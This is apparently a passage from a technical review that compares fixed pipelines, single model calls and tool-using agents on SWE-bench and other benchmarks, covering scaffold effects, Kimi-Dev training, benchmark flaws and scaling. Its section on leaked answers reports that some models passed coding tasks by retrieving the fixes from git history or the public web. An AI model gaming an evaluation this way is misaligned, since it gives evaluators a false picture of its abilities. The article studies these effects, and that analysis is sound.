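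The five scaffolds also solved different problems. Together they solved 184, but only 52 of those were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the scaffold limits what a model can do, since even the best one missed 37 problems that the same model solved elsewhere. That conclusion is probably too strong, because GPT-4o's output varies from run to run, so five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems between them than any one run. Some scaffold failures are clearly mechanical, though. Hao and colleagues found that agents often submitted an empty patch because they had committed their changes too early. Adding only a check before submission raised one agent's pass rate by over 2%.

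The largest gap in an agent's favour comes from OpenAI's 2025 *o3-mini system card*. The company ran o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 477 of the Verified problems. The model scored 39% in the Agentless scaffold and 61% in an internal scaffold that let it edit files and debug repeatedly. The change of scaffold lifted it well above OpenAI's larger o1, which scored 48% in Agentless.

The two o3-mini runs differ in more than the scaffold. The version with tools was a slightly earlier checkpoint of the model, and it could run code throughout. OpenAI also averaged the tries differently. It gave the model five tries in Agentless and left out those that produced no usable patch, which if anything raises the pipeline's score. That score is in some doubt, because *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) lists o3-mini at high reasoning effort at 49.3% in a pipeline with the full 40 patches and 40 tests.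 With that figure, the gap falls from 22 points to about 12. The extra candidates may explain some of the difference between the two pipeline scores, but not all of it, because o1 scored almost the same in both sources (48% and 48.9%). The reasoning effort setting may account for the rest.

### Training a model on the stages of a pipeline

Yang and colleagues, mostly at Moonshot AI, used the pipeline to train Kimi-Dev, an open model with 72 billion parameters. An agent may take a hundred steps before it gets a single pass or fail, which makes it hard to reward the right steps during training. A pipeline splits the work into single responses that software can check one at a time, so they trained the model on the separate stages first and then turned it into an agent.

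The model learned two roles. The BugFixer writes patches and the TestWriter writes tests that reproduce the bug. Both roles require finding the right file and editing it correctly. Training had three stages:

1. The model, starting from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, read about 150 billion tokens. About 70 billion came from real code changes on GitHub. The other 80 billion were 20 billion tokens of synthetic examples, which the model saw four times over. Yang and colleagues excluded every repository that appears in Verified. The synthetic examples showed reasoning and agents at work, so the training was not purely agentless.
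2. It then studied reasoning examples in which another model, DeepSeek R1, played both roles.
3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, covered only the editing step. A patch earned a reward if it passed the real tests. A test earned one if it failed on the buggy code and passed once the real fix was in place.

When it repairs a bug, Kimi-Dev writes 40 patches and 40 test files, and the pipeline runs every patch against every test file that fails on the original code. Patch i then gets the score

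S<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> FP(i, j) / Σ<sub>j</sub> F(j) + Σ<sub>j</sub> PP(i, j) / Σ<sub>j</sub> P(j)

Here F(j) and P(j) are the numbers of tests in file j that fail and pass on the unpatched code. FP(i, j) counts the failing tests that patch i makes pass, and PP(i, j) counts the passing tests that it leaves passing. If the files hold 100 failing tests and 400 passing tests, a patch that makes 80 of the failing tests pass and leaves 380 of the passing tests passing scores 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75. The pipeline submits the patch with the highest score.

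Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each, the best score for a pipeline at the time. Three patches and three tests beat a majority vote over 40 patches, so running tests helped more than adding votes.

Yang and colleagues turned Kimi-Dev into an agent by fine-tuning it on 5,016 recorded sessions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had worked as an agent on synthetic bugs. In the SWE-agent scaffold, it then solved 48.6% of Verified in a single attempt. The stage-by-stage training greatly reduced the agent data needed. Qwen without that training needed about 400 million tokens of agent sessions to reach its best score, which Kimi-Dev matched after about 8 million. Before any fine-tuning on agent sessions, however, the fully trained model did worse as an agent than the version that had skipped reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues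 suspect that it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's input and output format.

With one patch and one test, the pipeline solved 48.0% of problems, about the same as the agent's 48.6% in one attempt. The pipeline scored 60.4% when it had 40 patches to choose from. More attempts favour the agent, provided something can identify the successful one. At least one of ten agent runs succeeded on 74.0% of problems, while the pipeline needed 30 runs to reach 73.8%. Both figures rely on the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the successful run, and a firm fixing a new bug would not have those tests.

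The same study comes close to measuring the value of the agent's loop. The SWE-agent prompt suggests a sequence much like that of Agentless: explore the repository, reproduce the error, edit the code, rerun the test and check unusual cases. But the agent can return to an earlier step at any point and decides when to stop. Yang and colleagues checked the first patch in each session, before the agent had rerun the test. Over three runs of the 500 problems, 605 of those first patches were correct. By the end of the sessions, 718 were correct. Testing and revising after the first patch therefore added 113 successes, or about 7.5 percentage points. That figure includes the value of writing tests, which a pipeline can also do, and leaves out the value of exploring freely before the first patch.

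The table collects the comparisons that use the same base model, or nearly the same. A negative cost means that the pipeline did better.

| Base model and problem set | Pipeline | Agent | Architectural cost (points) | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Lite | 32.0% | 18.3% (SWE-agent) | −13.7 | Agent's score comes from its developers or the leaderboard |
| GPT-4o, Lite | 32.0% | 38.0% (MentatBot) | 6.0 | Closed commercial agent |
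| GPT-4o, Verified | 38.8% | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | −15.6 | Agent's score comes from its developers or the leaderboard |
| GPT-4o, Verified | 38.8% | 38.4% (AutoCodeRover-v2) | −0.4 | Agent's score comes from its developers or the leaderboard |
| o3-mini, Verified | 39% | 61% (OpenAI's scaffold) | 22 | Different checkpoint and averaging |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Verified | 50.8% | 49.0% (SWE-agent) | −1.8 | 40 patches against one attempt |
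| Kimi-Dev, Verified | 48.0% | 48.6% (SWE-agent) | 0.6 | Agent version had extra fine-tuning |

None of these comparisons is fully matched, and the results range from −16 to 22 points. The two large negative values come from SWE-agent on GPT-4o, an early agent on a model that predates the heavy training in tool use described earlier. The large positive value comes from a reasoning model in a scaffold built by the model's developer. The evidence supports a gap near zero for 2024 models in ordinary open-source scaffolds, and a gap of perhaps 12 to 22 points for at least one reasoning model in a good scaffold.

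### Pipelines and agents on later models

Pipelines have improved along with the models they use. GPT-4o solved 38.8% of Verified under Agentless in 2024. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 table, the January version of DeepSeek R1 reached 49.2%, the May version reached 57.6%, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose reached 58.2%.

Agents had improved further by the end of that year. Two of the people who built Agentless also worked on *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Live-SWE-agent* started from mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of code that can only run shell commands. Mini-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of Verified with GPT-5 at $0.28 a problem, and 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro at $0.46. Letting the agent write its own tools while it worked raised the Gemini 3 Pro result to 77.4%, at $0.48 a problem.

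These results weaken two of the original arguments for pipelines, simplicity and low cost. Agentless was simpler than the agents of 2024 and usually cheaper, but mini-SWE-agent is simpler still and cost less per problem than the $0.70 that Agentless spent on Lite. Part of the saving comes from cheaper and better models, and the problem sets differ. The results do not show that agents beat pipelines on current models, because *Live-SWE-agent* did not run GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro in a pipeline, and the 60.4% for Kimi-Dev comes from a much weaker base model. A pipeline on a newer model might score far higher. A later section discusses whether the gap widens or narrows as base models improve, which requires comparisons across several generations of models.

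The line between agents and pipelines has also shifted. The 2024 study counted Moatless as an agent, but *Live-SWE-agent* lists it with Agentless as one of the more agentless pipelines. The classification affects the cost comparison because Moatless was the cheapest GPT-4o system with a published price in that table. It solved 24.7% of Lite at $0.14 a problem, or about $0.57 per solved problem, roughly a quarter of Agentless's cost.

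### What the benchmark rewards

SWE-bench suits pipelines unusually well. Every problem asks for a patch to an existing repository, so one fixed sequence of steps can serve all of them. The repositories come with test suites, which can be run automatically on 40 candidate patches with little compute. About half of the issue reports in SWE-bench Lite already identify the file that needs the change. Small edits are often enough, since Agentless solved its 96 problems with only ten lines of context around each edit location. A firm whose bugs span several services, or whose code has few tests, should expect a larger performance cost from using a pipeline than the benchmark indicates.

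Some of the problems are also unfair tests of any design. In the Agentless study, Xia and colleagues classified the Lite problems and found that 10.0% lacked information needed to solve them, such as the exact wording of an error message that the hidden test expects. Another 5.0% suggested a misleading solution, and 4.3% contained the exact patch. Removing these left 249 problems. Agentless's score rose slightly, to 33.7%, and its rank did not change, so the flawed problems did not explain its result.

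The hidden tests probably disadvantage agents in one respect. The research organisation Epoch AI explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that a model may restructure the code in a conceptually correct way and still fail, for example because it renamed a method. Epoch AI therefore tells models not to modify the tests. An agent that can rewrite any file has more opportunities to fail in this way than a pipeline that edits a few chosen lines.

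### Flawed tests and leaked answers

OpenAI, which had created Verified, stopped relying on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its problems during training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

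OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The benchmark's public set has 731 harder problems in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew its support less than half a year later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. An independent audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24%. For example, some tests required class names that the issue report did not mention.

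Broken tasks that neither design can solve shrink the measured gap, as the unfixable bugs did in the earlier example. If 30% of tasks were broken in this way, a 10-point gap on the full set would be a gap of about 14 points on the sound tasks. Exposure to the fixes during training may also hide some of the gap, because a model that remembers a fix has less need to explore the repository. Either effect could differ between the two designs, so a simple formula can't correct the old scores.

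Leaked answers have the opposite effect, as they did on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026), an industry article, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the git history or the public web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of the 14-point drop may reflect lost access to ordinary documentation, and Hyrax's account is second-hand.

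A pipeline like Agentless reads only the current files. If anyone had run it with the same model and problems without blocking access to the repository history, up to 14 points of the measured gap between the pipeline and the agent could have come from the agent's access to the answers in that history.

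## Controlled comparisons on other kinds of task

Researchers have also compared designs on work other than bug repair, including tax calculations, customer service, production scheduling and matching ancient texts to their translations. With the same base model, one design often does better than another on some of these tasks and worse on others, so the architectural cost depends partly on the task.

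### Nineteen tasks on one base model

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, running 19 benchmarks on DeepSeek-V3.1. They wrote a set of tools for most of the tasks. Some tools were ordinary code, such as a calculator or a database query. Others were "pseudo-tools", which look like tools but pass a narrow question to another model call, for example to extract a patient's measurements from a medical note. That call receives only its question, not the whole history.

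The comparison covered three main designs. The fixed workflow was a hand-written program that called the tools. The agent was a ReAct loop with the same tools and a prompt generated automatically from a short task description. The single call used the agent's prompt but had no tools.

The workflow averaged 64% correct at $0.70 per 100 cases, the agent 56% at $1.66, and the single call 47% at $0.44. Each correct case therefore cost about 1.1 cents with the workflow, 3.0 cents with the agent and 0.9 cents with the single call. The agent cost more than the workflow on all 19 tasks. Relative to this agent, the architectural cost was −8 points for the workflow and 9 points for the single call.

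The table shows ten of the tasks, along with a second single-call design that used a prompt tuned by hand.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent | Tuned single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports | 75% | 32% | 57% |
| US income tax owed | 50% | 15% | 55% |
| Airline baggage fees | 98% | 89% | 46% |
| Finding a free calendar slot | 62% | 46% | 70% |
| Hospital records system | 87% | 69% | 0% |
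| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 52% | 56% | 11% |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 88% |
| Maths problems with tables | 90% | 97% | 96% |
| Questions on a table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 98% |
| Naming a geometric shape | 30% | 35% | 63% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 56% |

More than half of the workflow's lead comes from two tasks, financial reports and income tax. Without them, the lead shrinks from 8 points to about 4. The agent beat the workflow on seven tasks: the last five in the table and, by one point each, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and calculating medical scores from formulas. The customer-service test has only 54 cases, so the agent's lead there is two cases.

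Most of the agent's wins are on short questions that need no outside information, and these wins are weak evidence for autonomy. The untuned single call scored 93% on the penguin questions and 53% on the shapes, well above both the workflow and the agent. Breaking a short question into tool calls seems to have hurt both.

### Six weeks of engineering against a default prompt

Kumar and colleagues spent about six weeks building and tuning systems on validation data, while the agent in the main comparison ran with its default prompt. The agent's tool calls often failed because of syntax errors or unsuitable arguments. Kumar and colleagues write that tuning an agent can reduce such errors but is slow and expensive. The 8-point lead therefore comes from an unmatched comparison of tuned workflows with an untuned agent.

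Another of their experiments suggests that better tools can make an agent more accurate. A program found the most common reasoning steps in records of earlier runs and turned them into five pseudo-tools per task. On eight tasks, an agent on the older DeepSeek-V3 averaged 44% accuracy with the hand-made tools and 54% with the learned ones, while the hand-built workflow averaged 55%. But the agent's average cost per 100 cases rose from $1.15 to $11.17, compared with $0.49 for the workflow. One task, on the rules for basketball trades and signings, accounts for about $8.50 of the $11.17.

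Kumar and colleagues also improved the workflows automatically by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrite the code and keeping the changes that raised accuracy. The best version averaged 76% on the same eight tasks. That average overstates the method's benefit, because on some tasks Gemini found ordinary code that solved the problems without calling a model. This did not happen on the three sets of story puzzles, which include murder mysteries. On those, the best learned workflow averaged 73% at $0.37 per 100 cases, and the agent with learned tools averaged 71% at $3.48. The workflow scores are probably a little high because they come from the best of several rounds on the evaluation set. On these puzzles, at least, the accuracy gap seems to come mostly from engineering effort, while the difference in cost remains large.

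Tuning also raised the single call from 47% to 56%, level with the agent, at less than $0.50 per 100 cases. Much of the gain came from writing a procedure into the prompt. Without such instructions the tuned prompts averaged 50%. A procedure in a prompt is a kind of fixed workflow that the model carries out within one response. (On some tasks a second call extracted the final answer, so this design was not always strictly a single call.)

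The tuned call scored 0% on the hospital task and 11% on customer service, because both require querying a database. On the other 17 tasks it averaged 62%, compared with 63% for the workflow and 55% for the agent. When the prompt already contains the information needed, this study gives little reason to build anything beyond a good prompt.

### Fixed teams against a single agent

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found an effect of the opposite sign. They compared six multi-agent systems with one ordinary tool-using agent, all on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, over 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. Despite their name, five of the six multi-agent systems are closer to fixed workflows than the single agent is, because they follow a set procedure for dividing up the work and combining the answers. In LLM-Debate, for example, several copies of the model propose answers and discuss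 them before the software combines the results. The sixth, EvoAgent, changes its agents' prompts through an evolutionary search.

The single agent averaged 76.7% over three runs. The five systems with set procedures averaged between 67.9% and 74.9%, which is 2 to 9 points lower, and each trailed the single agent in every run. EvoAgent reached 79.7% but used 27% more tokens.

Fixed procedures sometimes used far fewer tokens than the single agent. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the subtasks and hands them to other model calls, used about 12,500 tokens per correct answer, against 30,900 for the agent. On HotpotQA, the multi-passage questions from the ReAct experiment, Jarvis scored 64.4% and the agent 63.1%, but the agent used 28 times as many tokens. Other systems did worse than the agent on both measures. ChatEval, in which models with different roles discuss an answer, used more than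 four times as many tokens and scored lower overall. In one run on grade-school maths, Fu and colleagues checked 371 problems where they could read the first speaker's answer. By the end of the process, 36 correct answers had become wrong and 6 wrong ones had become correct.

The direction of the difference also varied by benchmark. All six systems beat the single agent on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but lost to it on a 2025 set of competition maths problems, where the single agent scored 49% and ChatEval scored 4%.

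On GAIA's web-search questions, Jarvis scored 46.7% and the single agent scored 37.6%. The gap is 15 of 165 tasks in a single run, so chance may explain some of it. When Fu and colleagues repeated the test with the open model Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9% and Jarvis 26.1%, and every other multi-agent system also scored lower than the single agent.

They also ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, where the model could create and direct its own helper agents. It solved 66.7% of the GAIA tasks, using fewer tokens than either Jarvis or the single agent. They treat this as a separate case study because its software, limits and batching differed. Still, their reference agent was evidently far from the best agent that GPT-4.1 can run. Jarvis scores 9 points higher than the reference agent but 20 points lower than Claude Code. The 20-point gap is closer to what a firm would give up by choosing Jarvis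 over the best available agent, although it mixes the effect of autonomy with that of better engineering.

### When tools make the answers worse

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, compared plain step-by-step reasoning with a tool-using agent on questions that a model can often answer without tools. They took grade-school maths problems and HotpotQA questions and made further versions by adding plausible but unhelpful text. The agent had a calculator for the maths problems and search and reading tools for HotpotQA. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini.

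Plain reasoning scored higher in every case, by 14 to 33 points on the maths problems and by 0.6 to 2.5 points on HotpotQA. Its lead was even larger on the base versions of the maths problems, at 16 to 40 points, so the distracting text did not cause the gap on maths.

To find where the agent lost accuracy, Zhang and colleagues added its parts one at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini on the maths problems, the steps were:

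1. Plain reasoning scored 90.7%.
2. Switching to the prompt format for tool calls, with no tools available, lowered the score to 86.8%.
3. Letting the model make calls that returned only a placeholder lowered it to 48.8%.
4. Connecting the real calculator raised it to 76.6%.

The total gap is the sum of the three changes:

Acc(agent) − Acc(reasoning) = Δ<sub>format</sub> + Δ<sub>protocol</sub> + Δ<sub>tool</sub> = −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points

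Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling procedure a "tool-use tax". A placeholder result may mislead the model, which would exaggerate both the protocol loss and the calculator's gain. The sum of those two terms, about −10 points, is unaffected by this. In a further test where the tool returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2%, less than it had without tools, while both Qwen models rose slightly above their plain-reasoning scores.

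These are small models, and a calculator adds little to grade-school arithmetic. The result still fits the earlier ReAct experiment on HotpotQA. If a model can already solve the problem, the agent loop adds more ways to fail and little benefit.

In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that extra calls use. They ran open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on five developer tasks: writing short programs, spotting poorly structured code, finding security flaws, extracting templates from log messages and detecting anomalies in logs. They tested each model as a direct query, a single agent, a pair of agents and a team of four with set roles. The team is a fixed workflow, so the main contrast is between two bounded designs.

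The four-role team used 6.4 times as much energy as the direct query and took 6.1 times as long. The direct query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks. The team had the highest on the fifth, security flaws, using a mock court in which one call alleges a flaw, another answers as the code's author, a third summarises and a fourth decides. Of the 66 configurations with the best trade-offs between accuracy, energy and time, 36 were direct queries and one was a four-role team.

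The models' size limits how far these results generalize. The default context of 4,096 tokens may also have cut off longer exchanges between roles. Changing only the prompting strategy could move accuracy on log templates from 3.4% to 54.3%.

### Long texts and unfamiliar software

In other studies, the single call was the weakest design. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) compared three designs for aligning classical texts with their translations. The model receives a segmented text in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew or Tibetan and a continuous English translation, and has to copy out the English that belongs to each segment. The designs, all using Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and tested on 452 texts, were a single call, an agent that could write code and check its output's structure, and the same agent with a second model reviewing its work.

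| | Single call | Agent | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alignments recovered, 452 prepared texts | 93.4% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| Outputs in valid form | 437 | 452 | 452 |
| Cost of model use, all 452 texts | $1.16 | $2.03 | $6.02 |
| Recovered, ten long works taken whole | 71.5% | 84.3% | 92.1% |
| Recovered, the same works in short pieces | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

On the prepared texts, the agent led by half a point, which is within the margin of error. It was clearly better at copying text reliably. The single call retyped the English and sometimes altered it, for example by adding a quotation mark or "correcting" a name. In 445 of 452 sessions, the agent wrote code that cut the passages out of the supplied text. If altered outputs earn no credit, the agent leads by 7.3 points. A fixed workflow could probably close most of that gap by asking the model only for the boundaries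 and copying the passages with ordinary code.

Length made a larger difference. On ten whole works, each thousands of words long, the single call scored 13 points below the agent and 21 below the agent with a reviewer. Almost all of the gap came from the three longest works. When Metzger cut the works into pieces of about 850 words, all three designs scored about the same. But he used the correct alignment to decide which English belonged in each piece. A real workflow would have to find those boundaries itself, and its errors would carry over into the result. The single call and the agent also reached the model through different services, so the comparison is not fully matched.

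The loss from using a single call was largest in production scheduling. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave three models written descriptions of six factory and warehouse problems and asked them to write a script for a constraint solver, a program that searches for a schedule satisfying stated rules. With a single call, 14.8% of the scripts ran correctly as generated. With a multi-agent workflow that wrote the mathematical formulation before the code, 59.3% did. The workflow's rate was 80.6% on the four simpler problems, which implies about 17% on the other two if all six count equally.

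Unlike the single call, the workflow could look up the solver's documentation. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues found that the models could mostly write the formulation and that the main obstacle was turning it into working code, so access to the documentation probably explains much of the 44-point gap. The experiment shows a large performance loss for a single call without reference material, but it is weaker evidence about the value of letting a model choose its own steps. The workflow was partly agentic, since the developers set the order of the stages while the model chose which documentation to read.

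### Task features that predict the gap

None of these studies rated its tasks beforehand to predict which design would perform better, so any pattern is inferred after the fact. Which design performs better seems to depend on whether a developer can list the steps in advance, whether the task needs live data or feedback from running something, and whether the work can be checked reliably along the way.

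Fixed workflows did best where the same steps work for every case. Answering a question on a financial report means finding the right figures and then doing a calculation, and working out a tax bill means following the form. The workflow led the agent by 43 points on the financial questions and 35 on the tax bills. The claim that agents win when the steps are unpredictable has less support here because few of these benchmarks contain such tasks. The best evidence for it is Claude Code's 20-point lead over Jarvis on GAIA. The software repair results also support it, since agents did better when the bug report gave no clue to the bug's location.

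The need for live data predicts when a single call will fail, but it does not by itself mean that an agent will beat a fixed workflow. On the hospital records the single call scored zero, yet the workflow beat the agent by 87% to 69%, because the developers knew which records to fetch. An agent helps more when the result of one step decides the next. Kumar and colleagues also tested a design in which the model wrote a complete program of tool calls for each case before seeing any results. It solved 15% of the customer-service cases, while the agent, which could react to each result, solved 56%. Faulty programs may explain part of that gap, since the same design scored 2% on the basketball rules, which need no live data. The fixed workflow still solved 52% of the customer-service cases, because its developers had, in effect, foreseen most of the ways a conversation could go. They had written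 several variants of the workflow and used a model call to choose between them.

Whether extra model calls are worthwhile depends on having a reliable way to check the output. On Metzger's long texts, the reviewer could see that a run of passages was misaligned by one position, and its corrections fixed 116 segments and broke none. Few such errors remained in the short texts, where review fixed 16 of 9,833 segments and broke 13. ChatEval's speakers had only each other's opinions to go on, and they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. A fixed workflow can run a check as easily as an agent can, as Agentless did with its tests, so checks give both designs an advantage over a single call. They favour the agent over a fixed workflow only when a failed check calls for a different approach, such as opening another file, rather than another attempt at the same step.

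## Whether stronger base models widen or narrow the gap

Developers replace their base models every few months, so a firm choosing between a bounded design and an agent needs to know how large the gap is now and whether it is widening or narrowing. Two reasonable predictions about its direction conflict.

The gap may narrow, because an agent's loop partly makes up for the model's first-attempt mistakes. A weak model may have to run its patch for the date bug to discover a missing import. A stronger model writes the patch correctly the first time, so running the code mostly uses more compute. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Gai and colleagues (2026) that supports this view. According to that result, software around a model can compute things that the model cannot compute in one call, but the difference closes if the model gets larger,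 the task gets easier or the model reasons for longer before it answers. The next section covers longer reasoning.

Stronger base models may widen the gap because they make better use of the freedom to choose the next step. A weak model that can open any file often opens the wrong one, so a fixed order of steps helps it stay on task. A stronger model picks better files and changes course when an approach fails, while the workflow still follows the steps that its developers wrote for an older model. For similar reasons, Gwern expects the gap to grow as tasks get harder. Developers also now train models to plan and use tools, and a model can make full use of these skills only if the scaffold lets it act.

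Both predictions can be right, because the gap on the same tasks can widen and then narrow as base models improve. A very weak model cannot operate the tools, so it fails both as an agent and in a single call. A better model succeeds only with the tools, and a much better one solves every task in one call, which brings the gap back to zero. A study of only a few models may show only the widening or only the narrowing.

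### Small models with and without a workspace

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, varied both the base model and its freedom to act. They wrote 15 tasks based on their own work with urban transport data, such as cleaning a timetable, linking places of interest to the nearest stop, and producing a report with charts. Sixteen configurations of open models, all small enough for one consumer graphics card, attempted every task five times under three conditions, which makes 3,600 attempts:

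- **Single call.** The model returned all its files in one response. The software ran the submitted script once and did not show the model the result.
- **Single call with a summary.** The prompt also described the input files, with column names, data types and the first few rows.
- **Agent.** The model could read, write and edit files, run shell commands, and decide when to submit, within limits of 150 tool calls and 90 minutes.

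The summary helps separate the value of information from the value of acting. In all three conditions, ordinary code checked the finished files, and the model never saw the checker.

The table shows the eight Qwen models that ran in a compressed 4-bit format, ordered by single-call performance. The two 35B models use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token, so size alone does not determine the order. The last column is the number of single-call failures divided by the number of agent failures.

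| Base model | Single call | Single call with summary | Agent | Agent's gain over single call (points) | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 12.0% | 21.3% | 77.3% | 65.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 28.0% | 32.0% | 80.0% | 52.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.7% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 50.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 62.7% | 77.3% | 98.7% | 36.0 | 28 |
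| Qwen 3.6 35B | 62.7% | 76.0% | 97.3% | 34.7 | 14 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 65.3% | 81.3% | 93.3% | 28.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 72.0% | 86.7% | 96.0% | 24.0 | 7 |

The 2B model was too weak to use the workspace. It produced all the malformed tool calls and endless loops among these eight models, and 67 of their 115 failures as agents. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, did worse as an agent (1.3%) than in a single call (8.0%). Among more capable models, the agent's gain over a single call falls steadily as the single-call score improves, from 65 points for the 4B model to 24 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

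García-Carrasco and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much larger hosted model, once on each task. It solved all 15, both with a single call per task and as an agent. One task was to convert a file of Wikidata records into a clean table. The eight Qwen models failed it in all 40 of their single calls but solved it in 35 of 40 attempts as agents, so these smaller models needed a workspace for a task that DeepSeek solved without one.

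The narrowing is partly a ceiling effect. The five strongest Qwen agents all scored between 93% and 99%, so the agent's gain was roughly what the single call had left unsolved. The 15 tasks were too easy to show whether any of these models could have made much better use of an agent's freedom.

### Points fall while the failure ratio rises

The gap widens, however, when measured as a ratio of failures. The 4B model failed 66 of 75 attempts in a single call and 17 as an agent, a factor of 3.9. Qwen 3.6 27B failed 21 in a single call and 3 as an agent, a factor of 7. The single call gained more points from the stronger model, but its failures fell to about a third of the weaker model's, while the agent's fell to less than a fifth.

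The right measure depends on how the firm uses the output. If people redo each failed task by hand, the number of failures matters. In 75 attempts, the single call leaves 49 more failures than the agent with the 4B model but only 18 more with Qwen 3.6 27B, so the gap narrows. The result is different if a job consists of five such tasks and fails when any one of them fails. Assuming the tasks are independent, the 4B model finishes 27.6% of jobs as an agent and almost none in single calls, while the 27B model finishes 81.5% as an agent and 19.3% in single calls. The same success rates therefore produce a gap that widens from 28 to 62 percentage points on five-task jobs, even though it narrows on single tasks.

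The factor of 7 is based on three failures. With one more it would be 5.3, and with one fewer 10.5. The factor of 28 for Qwen 3.5 27B is based on a single failure. Most of the apparent widening also depends on what information the single call receives. When it received the summary of its input files, switching to an agent reduced failures by a factor of 3.5 for the 4B model (59 to 17) and 3.3 for Qwen 3.6 27B (10 to 3), so the factor did not grow with the stronger model. In points, the gap still narrows with the summary, from 56.0 for the 4B model to 9.3 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

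Another common measure is the odds ratio, which logistic regression uses. It divides the agent's odds of success by the single call's:

OR = [p<sub>A</sub> / (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)] / [p<sub>B</sub> / (1 − p<sub>B</sub>)]

This measure falls from 25 for the 4B model to about 9 for Qwen 3.6 27B, which agrees with the comparison in points. On balance, the experiment suggests that stronger base models narrow the gap between a single call and an agent on short tasks that the better models nearly always solve.

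The agent's extra compute also fell with better models. Across the eight models, an agent attempt used a median of about 110,000 tokens and 12 model calls, compared with 2,100 tokens for a single call. The 2B agent used 16.3 million tokens per solved task, while the Qwen 3.8 27B agent used 49,000. The 4B and 9B agents typically made 17 tool calls per attempt, and Qwen 3.8 made 8.

García-Carrasco and colleagues did not test a fixed workflow, which might have closed much of the gap. Crashed scripts accounted for 158 of the 338 single-call failures but only 2 of the agents' failures. A short workflow could run the script, return any error message to the model and ask for a correction, without letting the model choose its steps. The experiment therefore measures the loss from using a single call, and the loss from the best bounded design is probably smaller.

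### Scaffolds on harder questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested a related prediction that its author had registered publicly before collecting the data. He expected the strongest models to depend less on their scaffold than mid-tier models do. Five models answered 139 GAIA questions three times each in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct.** The ordinary agent loop, with a single role.
- **Planner, actor and rater.** One role writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third judges the answer and can send it back.
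- **Planner, then executor.** The model writes a complete plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then carries it out.

The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software error in handling Anthropic's web tool ended many runs of the Claude models, so the gap for those models depends on whether those runs count as failures or are excluded.

| Base model | Easier questions, lost runs as failures | Easier, lost runs dropped | Harder questions, lost runs as failures | Harder, lost runs dropped |
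|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction failed on the harder questions. With lost runs dropped, Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with a planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, also with lost runs dropped, the prediction held within the Claude family, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

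Some of this may be a ceiling effect. On the easier questions, the strongest models all reached about 84% with their best scaffold, which left little room for scaffolds to differ. The author also suggests that poor scaffolds may waste more of a strong model's ability when the questions are hard, but concedes his data cannot separate these explanations.

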